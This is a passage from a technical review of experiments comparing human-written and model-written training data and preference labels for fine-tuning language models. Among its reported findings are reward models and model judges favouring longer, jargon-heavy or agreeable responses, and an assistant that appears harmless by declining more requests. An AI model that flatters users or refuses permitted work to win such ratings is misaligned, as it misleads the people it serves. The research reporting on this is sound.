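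The 70B judge's results are better evidence. After training on human answers, it still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones (0.498, down from 0.620), so it was not choosing at random. But its self-preference fell from 0.238 to 0.060, compared with 0.115 to 0.179 after training on model answers. Some of the drop may be because the original Llama wrote the "self" summaries, so a model that has changed a lot in training is no longer judging its own style.

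### Why human answers move a model further

The SFT loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity. At the start of training, a typical human answer therefore gives the 8B model a loss of about 1.95 per token, against 0.28 for one of its own answers. The size of the correction also depends on how surprising each token is. A language model computes a score $z_v$ for every possible next token $v$ and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

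$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.76, about what a perplexity of 1.32 implies, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.24. At 0.14, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.04, the force is 0.86. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale these gradients, so the total movement isn't proportional to them, but human text keeps supplying large corrections after the model's own text has little left to teach.

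A model can therefore move further from its starting point when trained on human answers than when trained on model answers for the same number of training steps. In the Dolly experiment, this happened even though the human answers contained only about a third as much text. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that the larger shift may also explain why the human-tuned models lost more of their safety training.

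As with the swap by Fraser and colleagues, a larger change in behavior may therefore come from how much the responses differ from the starting model's own, rather than from anything the writers expressed. Even if the human writers hedged no more and refused no less than the model did, their unfamiliar wording may have disrupted habits the assistant had already learned.

### Experiments that test the explanation

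The benefit of model-written responses could come from their quality rather than their predictability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, says demonstrations moved from human-written to model-written because stronger models produce better answers than most people can write at scale. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tried to separate the two explanations. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B assistants on up to 1,000 questions at a time in math, coding and common sense, with answers from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5.

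Mistral's accuracy on grade-school math was 43.4 percent after training on human solutions to such problems and 59.7 percent after training on GPT-4's solutions. Training on common-sense questions also changed its math accuracy, which fell from 41.3 to 25.8 percent with human answers but rose to 46.2 percent with GPT-4's.

More detailed explanations were not the reason. On algebra, GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged about 327 tokens and led to 30.2 percent accuracy, while step-by-step versions averaged 452 tokens and led to only 23.9 percent.

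To test the effect of predictability alone, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and grouped the versions by perplexity. Mistral's algebra accuracy was 30.3 percent with the more predictable wording and 23.1 percent with the less predictable wording. The effect was much weaker on common-sense questions, where Llama 2 scored 65.5 and 65.4 percent. A paraphrase can be clumsier than the original, so this test does not fully isolate predictability.

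In another experiment, Mistral answered the questions first, and GPT-4 corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. These corrected answers should have been worse than GPT-4's own, but Mistral learned about as well from them. It scored 31.4 percent on algebra, against 30.2 percent with GPT-4's answers, and 56.2 percent on grade-school math, against 59.7 percent. The reasoning still has to be sound, even when the wording is familiar. When Mistral trained on its own common-sense answers, filtered only for the right final choice, it scored 58.6 percent, well below the 68.0 percent it reached with human explanations. Many of those self-written answers had reached the right choice by bad reasoning.

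In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B Llama 3 assistant on Python problems, using either human solutions or the model's own correct ones, and measured how far the weights moved. The size of the weight change was 17.75 with human solutions and 6.53 with the model's own. Performance on other tasks fell by an average of 34.7 percent with human solutions and rose by 3.1 percent with the model's own. The difference in weight change was smaller for a 2B Gemma model, at 5.69 with human solutions and 4.03 with its own.

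They then kept the human solutions but excluded the least predictable tokens, about a quarter of the total, from the training loss. For Gemma, this turned a 38.2 percent drop in performance on other tasks into a 0.4 percent gain. The human text was still there as context, so its origin alone can't explain the damage. But excluding a random quarter of the tokens also reduced the drop, to 8.6 percent, so training on fewer tokens helped in some way that predictability doesn't explain.

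The learning rate also had a large effect. At the lowest rate that Wu and colleagues tried, training on human solutions reduced the Llama model's performance on other tasks by only 1.6 percent. Anyone who compares human and model responses at a single learning rate may therefore be measuring the effect of a badly chosen rate for one of them. The distance the weights moved did not fully explain the losses either. Some regularized runs on human solutions moved the weights about as little as the masked training did, yet performance on other tasks still fell by between 3.5 and 11 percent.

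Researchers can also measure distance in a model's predictions instead of its weights, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the divergence from the base model on the new task reliably predicted how much the model forgot, under both SFT and reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. The divergence is a useful warning sign, but it does not by itself determine how much a model forgets.

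*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compared equal numbers of human and machine-generated demonstrations for robot control models and found the human ones easier to learn from. The average success rate was 97.7 percent after training on human demonstrations and 56.7 percent after training on synthetic ones. The synthetic movements were less predictable for the starting model. When the researchers limited the generator's speed and rotation to human levels, the starting model's loss on the synthetic data fell slightly below its loss on the human data, and results improved on eight of ten tasks. This supports predictability as the explanation over any general advantage of machine-made data, although learning language is very different from learning robot movements.

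Developers now also use models to rewrite human-written responses when preparing training data. The methods compared in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) have the model rewrite a demonstration in its own words, check the result and keep the original if the rewrite fails. A swap experiment could add a third arm in which the model rewrites the human answers this way without changing their claims, hedges or refusals. The difference between the human and model arms probably comes from content if the rewritten arm behaves like the human arm, and from wording if it behaves like the model arm.

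### How far the Dolly result carries

Both of the tuned Llama models were already assistants, so the experiment shows only how new demonstrations change an existing assistant. Some of the evidence on predictability extends to pretrained base models. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several correct solutions to each of about 80,000 coding, math and logic problems and trained each base model on the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability. Mistral 7B averaged 36.3 percent when trained on these solutions and 32.7 percent when trained only on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool. The experiment did not test training on human-written solutions, but it shows that the best source of solutions for one model may not be the best for another.

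Responses alone can also teach a base model a lot. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) trained base models on the responses from three datasets, including Dolly with its human answers, after deleting the prompts. Averaged over the datasets, people judged 90 percent of the replies from a 9B Gemma model acceptable, though it won only about 40 percent of comparisons with versions also trained on the prompts. Who writes the responses can therefore shape an assistant, apart from which prompts they are paired with.

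Model-written responses can also differ greatly in how well they train a model. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took real users' requests from a collection of chatbot conversations and replaced the chatbots' 2023 answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 405B. A base Llama 3.1 8B model scored 4.15 out of 10 on a chat benchmark after training on the best of the old answers, and 6.82 after training on the new ones.

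Ma and colleagues also compared human-written with model-written requests, using equal numbers of each and the same model to answer both. The human-written requests did better, scoring 6.20 against 5.61 in one such comparison. The study had no human-written responses, so this result concerns the prompts and can't show whether people or models write better answers.

In the Dolly experiment, switching from a single model's answers to a mixture changed two things at once. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on "one small model", it was learning from its own answers, and the 70B model's single teachers all came from the Llama 3.1 family. The mixture had more writers, and most of them came from outside the student's model family. Training on answers from a single Qwen or Gemma model would have separated the effects of these two changes.

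The human side was just as narrow, with brief answers from one company's employees. Longer answers from experts might be more or less predictable, and might change the model differently. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA could also enlarge the shifts. The perplexity spreads Schaffelder and Gatt report describe variation between responses, not between training runs. The doubling of output perplexity is probably too large to be caused by the random seed, but some of the differences between using one model teacher and several are small enough that they could be.

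### Whether a small share of human data is enough

A developer might get most of the benefit of human data by keeping a little of it. The best-known evidence comes from Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They used eight fact-verification and question-answering datasets in which each example is based on a source text, and replaced increasing shares of the human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total number fixed. Llama 3 8B's performance fell little until about 90 percent of its training data was synthetic, then declined sharply.

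Replacing 125 examples in a fully synthetic set of 5,000, or 2.5 percent, with human-written ones improved performance on all the datasets and with all three random seeds. (For one small dataset, the total was 500.) Adding 200 human examples to a synthetic set helped as much as adding at least 2,000 synthetic ones, and on one dataset it took more than 17,000 synthetic examples to match the gain.

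GPT-3.5 wrote the claims and questions as well as the labels and answers, so the prompts changed along with the responses. The test examples came from the same human-made datasets as the 125 restored ones. Synthetic answers tended to be longer than human ones, and one question-answering measure was an exact match with the human answer. A few human examples could therefore have helped by showing the model the expected format, which would make them useful for these tests but not necessarily for an assistant.

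*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that human and synthetic examples worked equally well for text classification in many languages, up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, human data kept improving the model while synthetic data stopped helping. This agrees with Ashok and May that the gains from synthetic data level off, but the paper does not test whether adding a small share of human data would extend them.

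Tests of mixing human and model-written data have been less encouraging. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which studies models that operate a web browser, reports small and inconsistent gains from adding human demonstrations to synthetic ones. On the same tasks, machine demonstrations were better training data than human ones. But the human set was smaller and noisier, and its tasks were less like the test tasks.

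Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent a fixed budget of $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic preference data, with 95 to 99 percent of it going to the human data. Almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two pure sources on average. People labeled the human data but did not always write the responses, and the prompts differed between the sources, so this comparison, too, does not isolate the effect of replacing human-written responses with model-written ones.

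It also did not test a small human share. By their estimate, human pairs cost $1.30 each and synthetic pairs one or two cents, so the mixtures at those budgets were between 13 and 60 percent human. In a separate test, training on small amounts of human data alone made performance worse. A Qwen model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41 percent of the time before training and 20 percent after training on 230 human examples, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can disturb an existing skill before it is large enough to improve it, which would fit the larger shifts that human text caused elsewhere.

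None of these later experiments repeats the 2.5 percent condition, so the original result still holds for the tasks and models of 2024. But it gives no good reason to expect that 125 human answers would noticeably change a modern assistant's hedging or refusals. A direct test would use the same prompts throughout, replace between 0 and 10 percent of the model answers with human ones, and take its test questions from outside the human dataset.

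## Replacing human preference labels with model judgments on the same response pairs

Replacing the labels is a cleaner experiment than replacing the responses. Both arms train on the same text, so length, wording and perplexity match, and the arms differ only in which response in each pair is labeled as chosen. If the human and model labels agree on 75 percent of pairs, the swap reverses the labels on the other 25 percent, and any change in the trained assistant has to come from those pairs.

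### How a model judge labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The judge model's prompt opens with instructions, which may simply ask which response is better or may resemble the rating guidelines given to human annotators. It may then include a few worked examples. It ends with the conversation, the two responses (numbered 1 and 2), and a phrase that calls for an answer. The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" rather than a written verdict, and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a soft label such as 0.7 to 0.3.

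The order of the responses can change the verdict, so the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. If $p_{AB}(1)$ is the probability of "1" when response A comes first, and $p_{BA}(2)$ the probability of "2" when A comes second, the label is

$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{AB}(1) + p_{BA}(2)\right]$$

Suppose a judge gives response A a 0.9 probability of being better than response B when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The average is 0.65, a weak preference for A. A judge that always gave the first response 0.9 would average 0.5 on every pair, so its labels would carry no information about which response is better.

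This correction matters most for small judges. When versions of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, compared pairs of summaries in both orders, the largest picked the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56 percent. In those cases, the largest nearly always picked the first summary, while the smallest nearly always picked the second.

Other changes to the judge's prompt have less predictable effects. With short instructions, having the judge write out its reasoning first raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 percent. With detailed instructions, adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent.

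How a judge scores responses also affects the trained model. Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback twice, once using GPT-4's single overall score to pick winners and once using the mean of its scores for separate qualities such as honesty. The benchmark average was 60.3 with the overall score and 61.0 with the mean, and truthfulness rose from 67.6 to 69.3. Both runs used the same judge, prompts and pool of responses, so a gap of this size between models trained on human labels and models trained on model labels could come from the scoring method alone.

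### Consistent errors and random ones

A label can be wrong because the annotator was tired or careless, or because they consistently favor an irrelevant feature. Both kinds of error lower accuracy, but they have very different effects on training.

In an invented example, two annotators each label the same 1,000 response pairs, and each gets 75 percent of the labels right. The longer response is better in exactly half of the pairs. The first annotator errs at random, so about 125 of the 250 errors favor the longer response and 125 favor the shorter one, and this annotator still chooses the longer response about half the time. The second annotator errs only by choosing the longer response when the shorter one is better, and so chooses the longer response in 750 pairs. A reward model trained on the second annotator's labels will learn to favor longer responses.

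Random errors weaken a preference but leave its direction alone. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a response that should win with probability $p$ wins with probability

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which stays on the same side of one half as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With enough pairs, training can recover the original preference. For a consistent bias, the probability looks more like

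$$p' = \sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta f)$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality, $\Delta f$ the difference in some surface feature such as length, and $b$ the strength of the bias. More data only helps the reward model learn $b$ more precisely.

Labeling a pair several times with the same judge model helps less than using independent annotators, because the judge's answers tend to share its mistakes. If three people each label a pair correctly 75 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. When Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from the same judge and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human labels went down. Swapping the order of the responses cancels a consistent position bias because the experimenter controls the order, but it can't cancel a length bias, since changing the lengths would require rewriting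 the responses.

Human errors aren't purely random either. People can share a taste for tidy formatting, and their labels sometimes favor responses that agree with the user. They also disagree because they want different things, which isn't an error. Using a single model judge replaces these varied preferences with one set of preferences applied to every pair. A comparison of label sources should therefore report both their accuracy and the features their wrong labels have in common.

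### Human and model labels in the same training pipeline

In an early direct comparison, Lee and colleagues took existing human-labeled response pairs for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, and the helpful and harmless portions of HH-RLHF. They had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 assistant with reinforcement learning. The two methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF).

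Human evaluators preferred the RLHF summaries to those of the starting model 73 percent of the time, and the RLAIF summaries 71 percent. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64 percent for RLHF and 63 percent for RLAIF. In direct comparisons, RLAIF won 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on dialogue, and neither result differed significantly from an even split.

Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which may have swayed the evaluators. After a statistical correction for length, the summary win rates fell to 61 percent for RLHF and 59 percent for RLAIF. Extra length therefore accounted for much of the apparent improvement, by about the same amount for both methods.

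Harmlessness was the exception. Evaluators rated 88 percent of the RLAIF responses harmless, against 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the starting model, and correcting for length slightly widened the gap between RLAIF and RLHF. The evaluators judged only whether each response was harmful, so an assistant could score well by declining more requests, without being more useful. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model's labels were better overall.

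The two arms differed in more than who chose the winner. The model's labels were soft, while the human labels named one response, so only the model arm had information about close calls. For summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, though this changed their accuracy by only about a point. A language model also helped choose the final checkpoint in both arms, which could have pulled the human arm toward a model's preferences. The researchers collected only about 2,000 rated examples across all their experiments, so they could have missed a difference of a few points.

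The experiment gives good reason not to judge labels by how often they agree with people. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices 76.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the one trained on model labels, yet evaluators liked the assistants trained with the two reward models equally. The first reward model had an advantage in predicting those choices because they came from the same dataset as its training labels. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labeled summaries, it agreed with people on 62.7 percent of pairs. The assistant trained with its labels still beat the starting model 68 percent of the time, which was not significantly less than the 71 percent achieved with the largest labeling model.

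Averaging the labels over the two response orders probably helps explain this. When the small judge's answer depended on the order of the responses, the averaged label was close to 0.5, so the judge's worst errors had little effect on training.

Adding the model's labels to the human ones brought no gain over human labels alone. The researchers noticed that the RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details, such as an author's age, where the RLAIF summaries did not, but a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. The judge was a PaLM 2 model, so these results don't show how current judges compare with people.

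### More wins and fewer satisfactory answers

A model's win rate can rise while its answers get worse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found this in *HRLAIF* when they trained a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English assistant with labels from GPT-3.5. For 240 test prompts, human evaluators chose which of two responses they preferred and judged whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

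| Model | Satisfactory responses | Win ratio against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Basic model labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic model labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic model labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Labels with answer checking, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training with basic labels, the evaluators preferred the new assistant's responses 58 percent of the time, yet found fewer of them satisfactory. The new assistant won mostly by adding detail and improving the presentation of answers that were already acceptable. Some of the added detail was wrong. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only the line, while the new assistant added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem.

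The drop from 62.9 to 58.3 percent is only 11 prompts out of 240, about one standard error if the two rates are treated as independent. The drop is more believable because scores on automatic benchmarks also fell. After 360 training steps with the basic labels, the average over four tests of knowledge, math and coding had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4.

The judge's labels matched those of human checkers on 78 percent of open questions, but only 56 percent of math pairs and 48 percent of multiple-choice pairs, the last no better than chance. On problems with a right answer, the judge tended to reward detail and style instead of correctness.

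Li and colleagues therefore changed how the judge labeled math and multiple-choice pairs. It first compared each response's final answer with a known solution, and a correct response automatically beat an incorrect one. The judge then ranked the reasoning among the correct responses, and pairs of wrong responses produced no label. Agreement with the human checkers rose to 80 percent on math and 82 percent on multiple choice. The new assistant kept most of the gain in wins, and its satisfaction rate was 65.0 percent. (This version also trained on about 1,000 extra pairs for harmful requests, so better labels may not account for the whole difference.)

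The study had no arm with human training labels, so it can't show that people would have avoided the problem. They might well have caused it too, since the evaluators who preferred the more detailed responses were people. If people had labeled the training pairs and been asked only which response they preferred, their labels could have rewarded the same style. A label swap should therefore measure both preference and correctness.

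### Fourteen datasets and one near match

People who claim that synthetic data works best often cite Ivison and colleagues' comparison of 14 preference datasets (counting both ways of scoring UltraFeedback) on one 13-billion-parameter model. Two of the datasets are the study's closest match for comparing labels. They came from AlpacaFarm, a project that collected preferences from both people and GPT-4.

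| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |

Training on GPT-4's labels gave scores 0.7 points higher on average and 1.6 higher on truthfulness, but 1.2 lower on safety. However, the GPT-4 set is twice as large, and Ivison and colleagues didn't cut it down to match. The gaps are also small. The truthfulness test has roughly 800 questions, so a difference of 1.6 points is within one standard error, even before accounting for variation between training runs. Neither set moved the average far from the starting model's 56.8. The comparison is compatible with a modest advantage for either label source.

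The ranking of the other datasets is even weaker evidence about labels. The five synthetic datasets average 58.3, using the better version of UltraFeedback, and the six human-labeled ones average 55.9. Two of those six are the Chatbot Arena sets, which scored badly mainly because safety fell sharply after training on them. Without them, the human average is 57.3. Leaving out UltraFeedback as well lowers the synthetic average to 57.6, so the two exclusions together shrink the gap from 2.4 points to 0.3.

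The scoring method also differs between the groups. HelpSteer, in which people scored each response on several qualities, has only 9,270 pairs but averaged 58.0, a higher score than three of the five synthetic datasets. Like UltraFeedback, it combines separate scores, which Ivison and colleagues consider one reason both did well for their size.

They also present evidence that the labels in UltraFeedback matter more than the quality of its responses. They built three sets of 10,000 pairs, using responses from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the pool, and used GPT-4's scores to choose the winners. The averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so weak responses were about as useful as strong ones when the same judge had ranked them. But nobody relabeled those pairs by hand, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better than people's would have been.

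### Evidence in favor of human labels

Two later studies appear to favor human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built reward models from 40 million public preference pairs, many of them labeled by models. Adding 12 million of these pairs without checking them gave no improvement over a small starting set.

In a smaller test, the researchers compared ways of filtering unverified pairs. Filtering by a group of model judges raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which they think may be noise. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the model judges similar pairs that people had already checked added another 0.9.

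Human annotators made the final decisions, but with a good deal of help from software. They could use search engines and leading language models, and had to use search when checking facts. For code, they had a model run the program. They also saw model-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain.

A second experiment tested how much the help mattered. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs under three conditions, with the rest of the curation process unchanged. The starting reward model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had the model-written notes, and to 74.2 when they used the full protocol and its tools. Reward models trained on the three sets before any curation differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgment is smaller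 than the largest difference between the uncurated sets.

This weakens the case for human labels as such. Unaided people and unaided model judges both added almost nothing, and the large gain came from people who could check responses by using a search engine and running code. A fair comparison would give a model judge the same tools, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't test. Their experiments also filtered pairs instead of relabeling a fixed set, so the arms ended up with different data. All these scores measure how well a reward model ranks responses, not how an assistant trained with it behaves.

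*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a true label swap. GPT-4o relabeled the response pairs in HH-RLHF and in the Reddit summary dataset, and the researchers used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on the human labels and on GPT-4o's labels for each dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on human labels beat the starting model 55.7 percent of the time, while the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2 percent of the time, no better than before training.

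Some of the "human" labels in this comparison had been reversed. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original labels, then flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction, 25 percent of them in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the summary data. With the original labels, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 51.0 percent, so 4.7 points of the 6.5-point gap came from the flipped labels and only 1.8 from the difference between people and GPT-4o. On summaries, the win rate was 59.4 percent with the original human labels and 59.2 percent with GPT-4o's.

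A gap of 1.8 points is about one and a half standard errors with this many test prompts, not counting variation between training runs. By this comparison, the study's human and model labels produce assistants of similar quality, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results on helpfulness and summaries.

The benefit of the corrections is consistent with human errors being partly random. A reward model trained on over 100,000 noisy labels can average out much of the noise, so its prediction for a single pair may be more reliable than one worker's label. The reward model could equally have made the labels more uniform in a way that the Claude judge happened to favor.

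Xu and colleagues' method trains a reward model on the judge's labels, finds the pairs where the model's output conflicts most with those labels, and sends some of them to human annotators. The corrected pairs then count several times over in the next round of training. After five rounds, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent, with human labels for about 5 percent of the full dataset. When the researchers ran the same loop without human labels, accuracy barely rose. It was 75.7 percent after five rounds on HH-RLHF, and on summaries it went from 74.7 to 75.2 percent.

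The stall shows that a reward model couldn't learn what the annotators wanted by training repeatedly on its own judgments of the data, but it doesn't show that the annotators were right. The test measured agreement with the same corrected human labels that the annotations came from, so adding those annotations was bound to help. A team that needs to match a particular group's preferences will need some input from that group. The argument for human input is much weaker for general chat quality, where no single set of labels is the standard.

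### Surface features: the labels or the training

Average scores can hide a difference in what two assistants have learned to value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote responses to add one feature, then rewrote them to remove it, so that GPT-4o had written both versions. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared them with the choices of four reward models.

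On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models chose the longer version 60 percent of the time, and people 34 percent. For jargon, the figures were 48 and 21 percent. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

Some of that conflict comes from noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the three raters on a scale where a two-to-one vote counts as two thirds, so even the most divided pairs score 67 percent. Agreement on length was 71.9 percent, which means the raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Even a sensible reward model would often conflict with such two-to-one majorities. For vagueness, where three of the researchers did the rating, more than half the votes were unanimous.

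Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small biases in the labels. To check this, they examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response used a list, it was labeled the better one 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

These figures support a more mixed answer. For lists, the models went further than the labels, with an 89.5 percent preference for the structured version in the controlled pairs. But people liked the structured versions about as much, so this was hardly a distortion. For jargon, the reward models' 48 percent was below the 54.4 percent in the labels. The labels already favored jargon far more than the later evaluators did, perhaps because technical terms often accompany real expertise in ordinary responses. The gap between the models and those evaluators could therefore arise without training amplifying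 anything.

Length and vagueness fit the amplification explanation better. In the training pairs, the labels correlated with these features about as much as the human evaluators' judgments did, yet the reward models favored both features more than people did. A simple bias in the labels therefore can't explain the extra preference. Training may have exaggerated a weak pattern, or the pretrained models may already have had the preference.

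Bharadwaj and colleagues describe those labels as human, but the collection merges several public datasets, so some of the labels may come from models. When the researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If one of these models labeled a preference dataset, the labels would contain that bias before any reward model was trained on them.

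Better labels can remove part of the problem. The researchers added between 500 and 1,000 pairs per feature in which the losing response had the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further. Conflict with the human majority fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by 3 points for length, too little to distinguish from chance, and rose slightly for lists and agreement.

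A team could tell the two causes apart by having people and a model judge each label the same ordinary pairs, training a reward model on each set of labels, and then giving the controlled pairs to the people, the judge, and both reward models. If the judge and the reward model trained on its labels both choose the longer version 60 percent of the time, the bias came from the labels. If the people choose it 34 percent of the time but the reward model trained on their labels chooses it 60 percent of the time, replacing the human annotators would not fix the bias.

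## Changing the prompts while keeping the annotator

Labels from the same annotator can teach a model different behaviors depending on the prompts. Suppose one person labels response pairs for a homework site and for a humor forum. Homework questions rarely mention chest pain, so labels from that site teach a model little about how much to hedge about symptoms. If both responses to every homework question simply answer it, the labels can't reward or punish refusals. The person may also reject a joke on the homework site but choose it on the forum, because the task is to pick the clearest explanation on the site and the funniest reply on the forum.

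Prompts therefore affect which situations the data covers, which differences between responses appear at all, and what annotators try to reward. A rough count shows how these combine. For a behavior such as refusing, let $d(p)$ be the share of pairs for prompt $p$ in which only one response refuses, and let $w(p)$ be how often the annotator picks the refusal in those pairs. Among $N$ pairs, the number of wins for refusals minus the number of losses is

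$$N \sum_p \Pr(p)\, d(p)\,\big(2w(p) - 1\big)$$

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, 10 percent of the prompts are sensitive, and exactly one of the two responses refuses in 30 percent of the sensitive pairs, which leaves 3,000 pairs that bear on refusals. If the annotator picks the refusal in 40 percent of those pairs (a rate of $w = 0.4$), refusals win 1,200 comparisons and lose 1,800, a net of −600. With the same annotator but 40 percent sensitive prompts, the net is −2,400. If the response writers never refuse, the net is zero. Only $w$ describes the annotator's choices, and even $w$ can change with the prompt.

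### Response sampling as a separate cause

PRISM and Community Alignment are datasets of human preferences about values. Annotators for both got the same instruction to start conversations about their values with a language model. Movva and colleagues nevertheless found that the paired responses differ from each other in quite different ways in the two datasets.

In PRISM, the two responses often differ in whether they engage with the question. On abortion or religion, for example, one gives concrete information and the other declines to answer. Responses that decline to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic win 14 points less often, and those with a neutral, formal tone win 9 points more often. In Community Alignment, nearly all the responses engage with the question, and they differ in content. For example, some recommend practical steps and others a change of mindset, and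 the practical ones win 17 points more often.

Movva and colleagues think differences in how the responses were generated probably explain why, judging by the labels, PRISM's annotators seem to care about refusals and Community Alignment's about practical advice. The PRISM team sampled responses independently from 21 models, while the Community Alignment team had one model write four responses with diverse values. Movva and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the datasets also differ in their annotators and languages.

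In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the effect of sampling. They first asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday prompts. The responses varied along two standard dimensions from research on values: traditional versus secular, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely along both, but the 21 models' own English responses were almost all secular and favored self-expression.

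When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one was traditional for only 15 percent of prompts on average, and at least one favored survival values for 30 percent. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily bring more varied values. (A GPT-4o judge classified the values, with an accuracy of 80 to 91 percent on responses whose values the researchers already knew.)

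With 1,000 prompts, independent sampling gives annotators about 150 chances to pick a traditional response, and we can't tell from the other 850 labels whether they would have wanted one. Zhang and colleagues showed that this limits training. They tried to steer models toward each of the four values with PRISM data, using SFT, DPO, GRPO and a prompting-only method. All four methods worked poorly with independently sampled responses, even those from 21 models, and substantially better with the deliberately varied ones, which came from a single model asked for variety.

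The effects of this third cause, the response pool, are easy to mistake for those of the annotators or the prompts. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ mostly in style and length and very little in stance, and suggests that this is why preference training on them hardly changes the values a model acquired during SFT. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and people labeled HH-RLHF, so the lack of contrast does not depend on who judged. Relabeling either dataset could not teach a model much about stances that the responses rarely express.

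A team that plans to swap prompts should generate responses the same way for both sets, then count the pairs in which only one response shows the behavior being studied. If only one response hedges in 12 percent of pairs from one set and 2 percent from the other, the trained models may hedge differently even if the annotators have the same preference about hedging.

### Why the taste for jokes on Reddit is hard to interpret

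Reddit users favor informal replies and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavor them. Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having the same language model read 10,000 response pairs from each and mark which response in a pair showed a feature more strongly. They also corrected for length. The contrast is therefore unlikely to come from measuring jokes differently in each dataset.

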